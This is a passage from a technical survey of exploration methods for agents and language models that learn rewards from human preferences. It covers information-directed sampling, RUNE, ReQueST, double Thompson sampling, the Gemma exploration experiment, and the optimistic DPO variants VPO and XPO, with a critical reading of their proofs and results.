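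That target can also be too ambitious, as in the example Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) give in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* of learning to play Go optimally on a mobile phone. Their agent pursues a simpler target, chosen by weighing the bits needed to learn it against the reward lost by settling for it, and uses information-directed sampling to learn it. Similarly, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) argues that when actions are related, a "blurry" version of the unknown parameter is enough for low regret.

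### Learning from preferences

In these bandits the agent observes the reward of each trial. Later work that *A Bit Better?* (2021) lists extends the method to partial monitoring, where an agent may not see the reward it earns. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, apply it to an agent that acts over many steps and learns about reward only from a human's comparisons. Each episode has four steps:

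1. Compute the posterior over environments, where an environment includes both the transitions and the reward function.
2. Choose the policy with the best combination of expected return and information gain.
3. Run this policy once and a fixed baseline policy once.
4. Ask the human which trajectory is better, and update the posterior with the Bradley-Terry model.

The objective in step 2 is

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I(\chi;\, \tau_0, \tau_1, y, \rho \mid \mathcal{D}),$$

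where $\chi$ is the learning target, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the two trajectories, $y$ is the human's preference and $\rho$ is the list of rewards along the trajectories. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much return the agent will give up for information.

This is a sum instead of a ratio, but the two are closely related. For any regret $\Delta$ and information gain $g$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{\Delta^2}{2\lambda g} + \frac{\lambda g}{2}.$$

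Summing this over $T$ steps and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives the same limit as before, $\sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, H}$, where $H$ is now the entropy of the learning target. In the 64-option example, any $\lambda$ between about 0.55 and 2.65 gives the same choices as the lowest-ratio rule.

The agent learns a simplified version of the environment, called the surrogate environment. Qi and colleagues divide all possible environments into $K$ groups, so that the best policy for any environment earns the same return, to within $\varepsilon$, in every other environment in its group. The surrogate is the posterior average of the group that contains the true environment, so the agent only has to find the right group. For example, if the only unknown is a reward between 0 and 1 and errors of 0.1 are harmless, ten groups suffice and the agent needs at most 3.3 bits, whereas learning the exact reward would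 take infinitely many.

For episodes of $L$ steps, and a large enough number of episodes $T$, the bound on total regret is

$$\alpha \sqrt{T L \log K} + T\varepsilon + T_0.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how much the best achievable return and the individual rewards can vary, and is at most $L+1$. $T_0$ does not depend on $T$. With $\varepsilon = 1/T$, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks toward zero. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound grows as $L^2\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

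The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a finite number of groups can cover all the environments, and that nonzero probabilities never come arbitrarily close to zero. It also assumes that the posterior eventually concentrates on the true environment. Taken literally, this assumption is too strong, because comparing trajectories of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every reward. This ambiguity is harmless because the constant does not affect which policy is best.

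A more serious problem with $\rho$ is that the objective counts the information in the rewards along the trajectories, but the agent never sees those rewards. Suppose the rewards would settle a one-bit question, while the human's answer provides only a tenth of a bit. The agent then counts one bit in the first episode and about 0.9 bits in the second, although it has learned only a tenth of a bit by then. The last inequality in the derivation above fails for information that the agent counts but does not receive. The published proof sums these terms as if the rewards were part of the agent's history, so the bound needs a further argument to cover preference feedback.

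Because constructing the groups is hard, Qi and colleagues also propose an approximate version. It adds a bonus to the reward for each state-action pair, and the bonus is larger where plausible environments differ more from their average. Standard reinforcement learning can then find the policy. The information term in this version leaves out the human's answer, so it rewards visits to uncertain states even when a comparison would reveal nothing about them.

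The regret in this analysis covers only the chosen policy. It includes no penalty for the baseline's poor trajectories or for the human's answers. The agent also has to request one comparison per episode, even when it has little left to learn.

### Choosing whom to ask, and at what price

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) make asking optional and let the agent choose which teacher to ask. Each teacher has a rationality parameter, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and a penalty that the agent incurs for asking. At every step, the agent either takes an action or asks a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items, such as an apple and a banana. When it takes an action, it receives an item and earns that item's reward, but it sees only the item. They call this problem a hidden utility bandit.

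Their agent keeps probabilities for the items' rewards and for the items each action produces. It simulates many possible sequences of actions and answers, then takes the step with the highest estimated total reward after costs. Unlike the information ratio, this method accounts for how later answers might build on earlier ones. With enough simulations per step, the agent's choices converge to the best ones given its beliefs.

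A less accurate teacher can be more useful than a more accurate one. In one task, a system recommends conferences to a student, and professors compare types of paper. Papers about benchmarks are worth 5 to the student. If papers about applications are worth 8, the system should recommend ICLR, but if they are worth 6, it should recommend ICML. A nearly perfect professor prefers the application paper in both cases, so the system learns nothing from the answer about which conference is better. A professor with rationality 1 would prefer it 95 percent of the time in the first case and 73 percent in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, this professor's answer provides an average of 0.07 bits of information about which conference is better.

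A teacher's answers can also be too noisy to provide much information. The task's three professors have rationality 0, 0.01 and 50, and an answer from the professor with rationality 0.01 provides only about 0.00002 bits about this question.

Over 20 versions of the task, active teacher selection earned more discounted reward than agents that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. This comparison favors active teacher selection because the other agents asked the middle professor, who is right only about 52 percent of the time even when one paper is worth 8 and the other 1. A fairer test kept the planner but picked the professor at random for each question. That agent usually failed to find the best conference, so the choice of teacher clearly mattered. When Freedman and colleagues raised the penalty for asking a professor, the agent using active teacher selection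 asked less, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

The second task is a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" are medical tests: a symptom survey for \$1.20, an antigen test for \$42 and a more accurate laboratory test for \$62. Active teacher selection found the best vaccine with few tests. An agent that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average, because it paid for no tests. It never learned which vaccine worked best, but that knowledge would mainly help people outside the trial, and the reward doesn't include benefits to them. An agent that considers only how answers help its own task will ask too few questions when other people could also use the answers.

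An agent may also get two kinds of feedback and have to choose which one to use for exploring each action. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) studies a bandit in which the agent observes the reward of one action and a comparison of two actions in every round, with regret counted separately for each kind of feedback. Its DecoFusion algorithm divides the inferior actions into two sets and uses a different kind of feedback to rule out each set. This avoids incurring the higher of the two regrets for any action, and the total regret is within a constant factor of the best possible.

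To compare teachers, the agent needs to know how reliable they are. Freedman and colleagues estimate this by giving all the teachers the same comparison, for which the agent already knows the better option. If one teacher is right 73 percent of the time and another 95 percent, the second has about three times the rationality of the first. The estimate assumes that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how often they make mistakes. A teacher with different values would look unreliable, and the agent might stop asking that person.

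## When reward uncertainty guides exploration better than novelty

In a bandit, an agent can try any action or ask any available question immediately. A robot that learns from human comparisons of its own behavior can ask only about what it has already done, so the way it explores limits its questions. If it has never touched a door handle, it has no clip of a door opening to show the human. An exploration bonus for uncertainty about reward should lead it to behavior worth asking about.

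### A bonus for disagreement about reward

RUNE, the method that Liang and colleagues propose, trains the agent on the reward

$$r_t = \bar{r}(s_t,a_t) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s_t,a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward ensemble's predictions. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks at the rate $\rho$, so the agent gradually turns from exploring to collecting reward. With $\rho = 0.0001$, one of three rates tested, the weight halves about every 7,000 training steps. Predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1, so disagreement among three reward models can add only a small bonus, at most about 0.06 per step.

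Only the teacher's answers change the reward models, so visiting a state does not by itself reduce this bonus. A state on which the models disagree keeps a high bonus until a comparison helps settle its reward. The agent also asks the teacher to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagree most, so visits to disputed states tend to lead to questions about them. If the teacher stops answering, the disagreement remains, and the bonus loses influence only because its weight keeps shrinking.

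Liang and colleagues added the bonus to the algorithm from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which trains an agent on comparisons and recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the reward models change. They tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or closing a window. The teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They also tested PEBBLE with three novelty bonuses, based on state entropy, disagreement among models of the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions), and error in predicting the next state. These also sped up learning on various tasks, but RUNE learned fastest on every task in the comparison.

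The table shows selected final success rates for PEBBLE with and without RUNE's bonus. Each entry is the average of five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

| Task | Queries | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
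| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |

The bonus did not lower the average in any of the 14 reported combinations of task and query budget. But each average comes from only five runs, and the runs varied widely. The difference on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries may be due to a single run, since four perfect runs and one complete failure would give exactly 0.80 ± 0.40.

There is better evidence that the bonus helps the agent learn the reward itself. On Door Open, the reward models ended up closer to the true reward when the agent explored with the bonus. On Window Close, cutting queries per session from 50 to 10 greatly reduced PEBBLE's final success rate but not RUNE's.

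These results don't show that an agent can do without novelty, because every agent in the comparison, including RUNE's, explored for state entropy before its first query.

### Later tests and rivals

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, reran RUNE on six Meta-World tasks with budgets of only 250 or 1,000 queries. After a million steps, RUNE's average success rate was 60 percent, compared with 53 percent for PEBBLE. Almost all of that gain came from one task, Window Open, where RUNE reached 60 percent and PEBBLE 20. On the other five tasks, RUNE averaged 60 percent and PEBBLE 59, and on Door Lock RUNE did worse, with 54 percent to PEBBLE's 82. RUNE's bonus helped more when added to another algorithm, Meta-Reward-Net, where it improved results on all six tasks and raised the average from 54 to 70 percent.

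Maps of the robot's movements suggest that RUNE did badly on Door Lock because the robot showed no clear tendency to explore around the lock. Reward models can disagree about many places that have nothing to do with the task, and a bonus for disagreement rewards the robot for visiting any of them. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from fixed datasets, similarly argues against learning the reward accurately in regions with low return.

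Ni and colleagues instead divide one density by another:

$$g(s) = \frac{f_{\text{preferred}}(s)}{f_{\text{visited}}(s)}.$$

The numerator comes from the human's preference data and the denominator from the agent's visits. The bonus, a rescaled version of $g$, is therefore largest in places the human seems to favor and the agent has rarely visited. Within 200,000 steps on Door Lock, the robot was concentrating on the area around the lock. The full method averaged 86 percent when built on PEBBLE and 97 percent when built on Meta-Reward-Net. Part of the improvement came from a new rule for choosing queries, which favors pairs of clips with a lot of movement in different directions because people can compare them easily.

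Another approach is to plan with several kinds of uncertainty at once. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train ensembles of reward models, dynamics models and value functions, which estimate the return beyond the end of the plan. At every step, the agent imagines action sequences and picks the one with the highest

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\bar{r}_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\bar{q}_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big),$$

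where $\bar{q}_H$ is the estimated value at the end of the plan, and $\sigma^r$, $\sigma^d$ and $\sigma^q$ measure uncertainty about reward, dynamics and value. The agent also uses uncertainty about reward to choose which clips to show the teacher. The table gives average success rates over the course of training on ten Meta-World tasks:

| Version | Average success (percent) |
|---|---|
| All three bonuses | 76.1 |
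| No reward bonus | 75.5 |
| No value bonus | 74.3 |
| No dynamics bonus | 69.8 |
| All three bonuses, but ordinary choice of queries | 69.3 |
| No bonuses and ordinary choice of queries | 62.6 |
| RUNE | 60.8 |

The version with no bonuses is a better baseline than RUNE for measuring what the bonuses add, because RUNE does not plan ahead with a dynamics model. Removing the reward bonus lowered the score by less than one point, while removing the dynamics bonus lowered it by more than six. Reward uncertainty seems to have been more useful here for choosing which questions to ask than for choosing where to go. This is consistent with the agent starting with no model of the dynamics and no earlier experience. The smaller gaps may be noise, because results on the harder tasks varied a lot between runs.

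Human comparisons can also direct exploration without an estimate of uncertainty. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) write in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that agents that seek only novelty spend too long on irrelevant parts of a large environment. In their method, HuGE, people judge which of two states is closer to a goal, and a network trained on their answers estimates the distance $d(s)$ from each state to the goal. The agent picks a state it has already visited, with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d(s)}$, then returns to it and acts at random from there. With $\alpha = 1$, it is about seven times as likely to pick a state at distance 1 as one at distance 3, while with $\alpha = 0$ it picks evenly among all visited states.

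HuGE trains the policy to reach states the agent has already reached, not to maximize a reward learned from these answers. A wrong answer therefore misdirects exploration but does not change the policy's objective. In a simulated kitchen, HuGE learned from 2,678 judgments by 109 untrained annotators. A physical robot, starting from five demonstrations, learned to pick up and place objects in 20 hours with about 130 judgments. The evidence against novelty is more limited, because Torne and colleagues ran their novelty-seeking baseline on only one of six simulated tasks, a maze of four rooms.

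### Rewards that skip the informative action

Novelty can do worse than waste time. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, from the first section, agents that seek rare or surprising observations play with the random display and skip the inspection that would tell them about the alarm. Empowerment, a reward for being able to influence future observations, has the same effect. The three rewards favor the display for different reasons:

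- Under the count bonus, the display pays more because it keeps producing several different symbols, while an agent that inspects the machine sees almost nothing but zeros afterward.
- Under the surprise reward, the display's random color is worth one bit each time it appears, however well the agent knows the rule behind it.
- Under empowerment, pressing a button changes the digit on the display, which is worth one bit, but after an inspection the display is off and the buttons do nothing.

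An agent can avoid this mistake if its reward depends on how its beliefs change. Let $q$ be its probabilities over possible worlds before an observation and $p$ its probabilities afterward. Viteri and colleagues study four such rewards:

$$\sum_w p_w \log_2 \frac{p_w}{q_w}, \qquad \sum_w (p_w - q_w)^2, \qquad \sum_w \big(\sqrt{p_w} - \sqrt{q_w}\big)^2, \qquad \sum_w |p_w - q_w|.$$

They are called information gain, Brier gain, the Hellinger reward and the absolute reward. The display's known randomness doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the alarm, so it earns no reward under any of them. As long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones, all four lead the agent to inspect the machine.

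A second example separates them. There are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four independent yes-or-no facts. One option reveals all four facts at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Without discounting, the total rewards are:

| Reward | Four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
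| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute rewards favor the option that reveals less, because several small changes in belief can add up to more than one large change. With information gain and Brier gain, the expected total depends only on the beliefs the agent starts and ends with, so the agent earns nothing extra by learning in stages. The same arithmetic would apply if the 16 worlds were 16 reward hypotheses and the two options were ways of questioning a human.

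Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain and Brier gain always increase when the agent explores strictly better, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and that the agent gives every world a positive probability at the start. One policy explores strictly better than another if the agent's experience under it can stand in for everything the agent would have observed under the other, but not the other way around.

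The alarm example has infinitely many possible worlds, because the alarm may ring after any number of steps or never. An agent that skips the inspection but watches forever will eventually see the alarm if it rings, and will grow more certain that it never will as the silence continues. Without discounting, the agent gains two bits of information in total, the same as from inspecting the machine, so the two choices tie even though no finite period of silence can rule out a later alarm.

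RUNE's bonus measures how much uncertainty exists, whereas all four belief-based rewards measure how much uncertainty an observation removes. The bonus is a useful guide only if visiting states where the reward models disagree leads to answers that reduce the disagreement.

### When novelty has to come first

Before the teacher has answered any queries, the members of a reward ensemble disagree only because they started from different random weights, so an exploration bonus based on this disagreement contains no information about what the human wants. Lee and colleagues point out that an agent acting at random covers few states and does nothing coherent, so its first clips are hard for a teacher to judge.

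PEBBLE therefore begins with about 10,000 steps of exploration without any feedback. The agent's reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the states already visited, which takes little computation and increases state entropy. In a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk from 1,400 comparisons, this stage made learning faster and improved the final policy. It also improved an older algorithm on two of three walking and running tasks. Choosing queries by uncertainty beat choosing them at random on the four-legged robot task but made no difference on the two simpler tasks.

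With this start, Lee and colleagues taught simulated robots new behaviors by answering the queries themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 comparisons, and a four-legged one learned to wave a front leg from 200. No behavior took more than an hour of human time.

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, provide a theoretical argument for the same order. In the first stage of their method, the agent explores with a novelty bonus and stores what it sees, a procedure known as reward-free exploration. In the second stage, it asks a human whether particular actions in the stored data are good or bad. It picks the state-action pair $z$ with the largest

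$$b(z) = \max_{f, f'} |f(z) - f'(z)|,$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are any two models of the human's answers that nearly agree on all the pairs picked so far. This resembles disagreement within an ensemble, but it covers every model under consideration. The formula does not depend on the answers, so the agent can pick all its questions before the human answers any of them. It then plans with the stored data and does not return to the environment.

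The number of questions grows roughly as $H d_R^2$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $d_R$ measures the complexity of the model of the human's answers. It does not depend on how complex the environment is or how close to optimal the policy must be, because the true reward of each action is either 0 or 1. Kong and Yang assume that the human judges every action correctly with a probability that exceeds one half by a fixed margin, for example at least 80 percent of the time. Once the agent has an accurate enough estimate of the probability that the human answers 1, rounding it gives the exact reward, and further questions add nothing. They also assume that the agent considers the true model of the human's answers. The guarantee is weaker or does not apply when rewards are on a continuous scale or people find the actions hard to judge.

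The agent can reuse the stored data for any number of later tasks, repeating only the second stage for each one. An agent that explored to settle one person's preferences would probably have to collect more data from the environment for a new task, because its existing data would be concentrated on states that mattered for those preferences.

### Asking about behavior that has not happened

Both kinds of bonus send the agent to places it knows little about, and some of those may be dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the agent ask about such places without going there. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

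1. Train a model of the environment on existing data, such as trajectories from random actions.
2. Use the model to invent trajectories, ask the human to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and train an ensemble of reward models on the labels. Repeat until the human is satisfied with what the reward models have learned.
3. Deploy an agent that plans with the model of the environment and the learned reward.

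In the second stage, the agent looks for the trajectory $\tau$ with the highest $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$. Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability the model assigns to $\tau$, so the second term favors realistic trajectories. The agent uses four versions of the score $J$ in turn, each producing its own query. The first favors disagreement within the ensemble. The second favors high predicted reward, which helps find cases where the reward models overestimate the reward. The third favors low predicted reward, which provides examples of danger, and the fourth favors trajectories unlike those the human has already labeled.

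Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner farthest from the trap, so agents that got feedback only on their own experience almost never encountered the trap. In the test, the agent started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other reward models recognized none, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

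The queries also showed that the reward model had extrapolated wrongly. It had learned from a few demonstrations that moved up and to the right toward the goal, and it predicted higher reward for going even farther in that direction. The queries with the highest predicted reward therefore clustered in the far corner, where the human labeled them neutral.

The best kind of query depended on the task. Leaving out the queries about disagreement hurt performance on the map and in a test with handwritten digits. In a car-racing game, leaving out the queries with low predicted reward hurt most, because the car rarely left the road unless the agent looked for cases where it did. Novelty queries helped with the digits at first but later became repetitive and slowed learning.

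ReQueST depends on the model of the environment. Reddy and colleagues supplied this model themselves for the square map, while in car racing the agent learned it from random driving. Collecting such data can be dangerous, though one model can serve many tasks. A program also simulated the human labels. When the agent was tested from the same starting points as in training, ReQueST did no better than ordinary queries on the map or the digits, but it did better in car racing.

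*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) extended the method to three-dimensional environments, where it reduced unsafe behavior about tenfold compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The method could nearly eliminate unsafe behavior if people can collect the initial data safely and recognize states that are unsafe or nearly so.

### Which uncertainty to reduce first

Suppose a robot can do a familiar job worth 4, or try to tidy a room behind a closed door. Tidying is worth 10 if the door opens and the human wants the room tidied, and 0 otherwise. Testing the door resolves uncertainty about the environment, and asking the human resolves uncertainty about reward. The table shows the value of each piece of information, before costs:

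| Chance that the door opens | Chance that the human wants it | Test the door | Ask the human | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The two pieces of information are worth more together than separately when the robot is unsure about both. If it is nearly sure of one, most of the value comes from learning the other.

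The order matters because bad news from either source makes the other unnecessary. Let $p$ be the chance that the door opens, $q$ the chance that the human wants the room tidied, and $e$ and $c$ the costs of testing and asking. Testing first costs $e + pc$ on average, and asking first costs $c + qe$. If the robot would otherwise do both, it should test first when

$$\frac{e}{1-p} < \frac{c}{1-q}.$$

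Each side is the cost of a step divided by the chance that the step rules out the room. In a simulator, trying things takes almost no effort and getting human answers takes a lot, so novelty should usually come first, as in PEBBLE. On a physical robot that could break something, $e$ may be much larger than $c$. The robot should then ask first. If it has a good enough model of the environment, it can ask about behavior it has never tried.

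Novelty is also better when the agent does not yet know its tasks and the environment is small enough to cover. Reward uncertainty is a better guide once the agent can act competently, has one task that involves only a small part of the environment, and can get human feedback on what it finds. Its reward models must also disagree where they are wrong, since an error they all share produces no bonus. Between these cases, the agent can add the two bonuses, as long as the novelty bonus shrinks with visits and the reward-uncertainty bonus shrinks with feedback.

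The reward bonus should end when the human stops answering. Nabail and colleagues stop planning with bonuses as soon as the agent has used up its queries. RUNE's bonus shrinks on a fixed schedule, so it can fade while the human is still answering or continue after the last answer.

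## Exploration in training language models on human preferences

When a language model adds a word to a text, the next state is simply the old text plus that word. The model knows these transitions exactly, so what it has to learn from people is the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on human preferences, treats the model as a policy and its response to a prompt as the behavior to judge. Training runs in a loop:

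1. The language model writes two or more responses to a prompt.
2. A human sees two of them and picks the better one.
3. A reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, usually with the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The language model trains to produce responses with high estimated reward, and the loop starts again.

Step 4 usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the language model as it was before RLHF:

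$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and the KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.5 of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 148.

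Exploration in RLHF depends on which pair of responses the human is shown. In offline RLHF, the original model writes all the responses before training starts, while in online RLHF the responses come from the model as it improves. Most online systems explore passively, drawing both responses at random from the current model. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even when there are only two possible responses. If the reference model rarely produces the better one, a standard online method may stay well below the best policy for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$.

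### Double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran an early test of active exploration with a language model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses, and the agent picked two for comparison using one of four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two candidates at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favors candidates with high estimated reward, using a single reward model.
- Infomax takes the pair for which the predicted preference varies most across reward hypotheses.
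- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward hypothesis and takes its best candidate, then keeps drawing hypotheses until one has a different best candidate. After 30 failed draws, it takes the second candidate at random.

An example shows how the last two rules differ. Suppose that responses A and B have rewards of 6 and 5, in an unknown order, and responses C and D have rewards of 3 and 0, also in an unknown order. The predicted probability that a human prefers A to B is either 0.73 or 0.27, with a variance of 0.05. For C and D it is either 0.95 or 0.05, with a variance of 0.20. Infomax therefore selects C and D for comparison, although neither could be the best response. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because under each hypothesis the best response is either A or B.

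In the experiment, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that did not help to find good responses. With about 3,000 comparisons, double Thompson sampling performed as well as passive exploration did with 30,000. It also performed much better than Boltzmann exploration, which shows the value of uncertainty estimates.

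The language model did not change during this experiment. At test time, it wrote 100 responses and returned the one with the highest estimated reward. The saving therefore came from better questions, not from an improving policy.

### The 2026 Gemma experiment

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined active exploration with continual training of the language model. They work at Google DeepMind and used a version of Gemma with nine billion parameters. Their agent processes prompts in batches of 64:

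1. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses. It picks each token, a word or part of a word, at random from the five or so most likely ones.
2. An ensemble of 100 small reward heads predicts the human's preference for each of the 120 possible pairs.
3. The agent sends the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads.
4. The 64 answers update the reward model and the heads, and then the language model trains on the new rewards before the next batch.

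The heads form an epistemic neural network with random priors and together increase the parameter count by less than 5 percent. Because they all use the language model's features, they can make the same errors.

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. A human's choice between the highest-variance pair, "positive" and "Neutral.", would reveal something about the right answer.

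Asghari and colleagues choose pairs by infomax, which does not weigh information against regret, although they call their method information-directed exploration. Infomax may work better here than it did in 2024 because the candidates come from a model that keeps improving, so the agent has fewer poor responses to ask about.

Under continual training, the performance of earlier online methods rose for a while and then collapsed. When Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for each response, performance did not collapse. The signal is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one in its pair, minus one half. If one response has a 70 percent chance of winning, the signals for the pair are 0.20 and −0.20. A nudge of 0.05 would change them to 0.25 and −0.15, so training would raise the preferred response's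 probability more strongly than it lowered the other's.

### How much of the gain came from exploration

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured performance by how often a simulated human preferred the trained model's responses to those of the original model. They compared four methods:

| Method | Source of responses | Pair shown | Language model changes |
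|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model | Random | After all comparisons |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Random | Every 25,600 comparisons |
| Online | Current model | Random two of 16 | Every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | Current model | Highest variance among 16 | Every 64 comparisons |

The information-directed method's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, so it includes the gains from both online updating and exploration. The difference between the online and information-directed methods is the best measure of the gain from exploration alone. These two methods' reward models also differ slightly, but the larger reward head used for exploration did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and exploration each brought enormous gains, but they report savings only relative to offline training.

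A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human. It was trained on real human feedback and was much larger than the Gemma model, so that its preferences would be hard to imitate. But its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and its preferences never changed. It also evaluated the final results, so a policy that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have looked better.

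The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, with a million comparisons doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate after $n$ comparisons,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(n/a)^{-b},$$

and extended both curves. The offline curve has to extend to 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiment used. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold saving at a million implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million would be only about 230-fold.

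### Optimism without uncertainty estimates

Another group of methods explores without an ensemble. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the fact that any policy is optimal for some reward function, namely

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Fitting the policy to the comparisons is therefore equivalent to fitting a reward function.

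Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, make this fit optimistic. Their method, VPO, picks the reward function with the highest

$$\ell(r, \mathcal{D}) + \alpha \max_\pi J(\pi, r),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the comparisons and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. Suppose that the human has compared responses A and B but has never seen C. Reward functions that give C a reward of 0 or 4 can fit the comparisons equally well. The second term favors 4, because a policy could then earn more by producing C. The next policy is likely to try C, and the human's answers will correct the estimate if it was too high.

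Adding the same constant to every reward increases the optimistic term without changing any prediction. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The optimistic term then simplifies to a penalty on the probability that the new policy gives to responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Reversing the term's sign makes the method pessimistic, which suits offline training.

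Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, makes a similar one-line addition to DPO, which lowers the probability of responses from the reference model. XPO also changes which responses are compared, pairing one from the current policy with one from the reference model. In a preliminary experiment, it matched the performance of other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduced a related method, SELM, which improved a model with seven billion parameters and another with eight billion on standard tests of instruction following.

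### Comparing the wrong pair

An optimistic agent can identify which response it is uncertain about and still request comparisons that reveal nothing about it. Li and Yan (2025) prove this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* with an example of three responses. Response $a_0$ has a reward of 1, $a_1$ and $a_2$ have a reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. VPO draws both responses in a comparison from its current policy, and in the simplest version of the example its calibration policy always produces $a_0$.

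In the first round, the probability that neither response is $a_0$ is $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. In that case, the human's answer provides no evidence about $a_0$. The optimistic term depends on how much better the new policy could be than the calibration policy, so VPO gives $a_0$ the lowest allowed reward, 0. It gives at least one of the other responses the highest allowed reward, $r_{\max}$. The next policy then produces $a_0$ with a probability of at most

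$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}.$$

With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 1 in 22,000. The next comparison will almost certainly be between $a_1$ and $a_2$ again. Since they are equally good, the human is equally likely to prefer either, and the answer does not reduce VPO's uncertainty about $a_0$.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16 percent, VPO's policy stays at least 0.5 worse than the best policy for $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, or about 11,000 rounds in the example. If $\beta$ were 0.02, which Li and Yan cite as close to the best setting for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the number of rounds would be more than $10^{21}$. The proof requires the calibration policy to produce the best response more than half the time while the agent almost never shows that response to the human.

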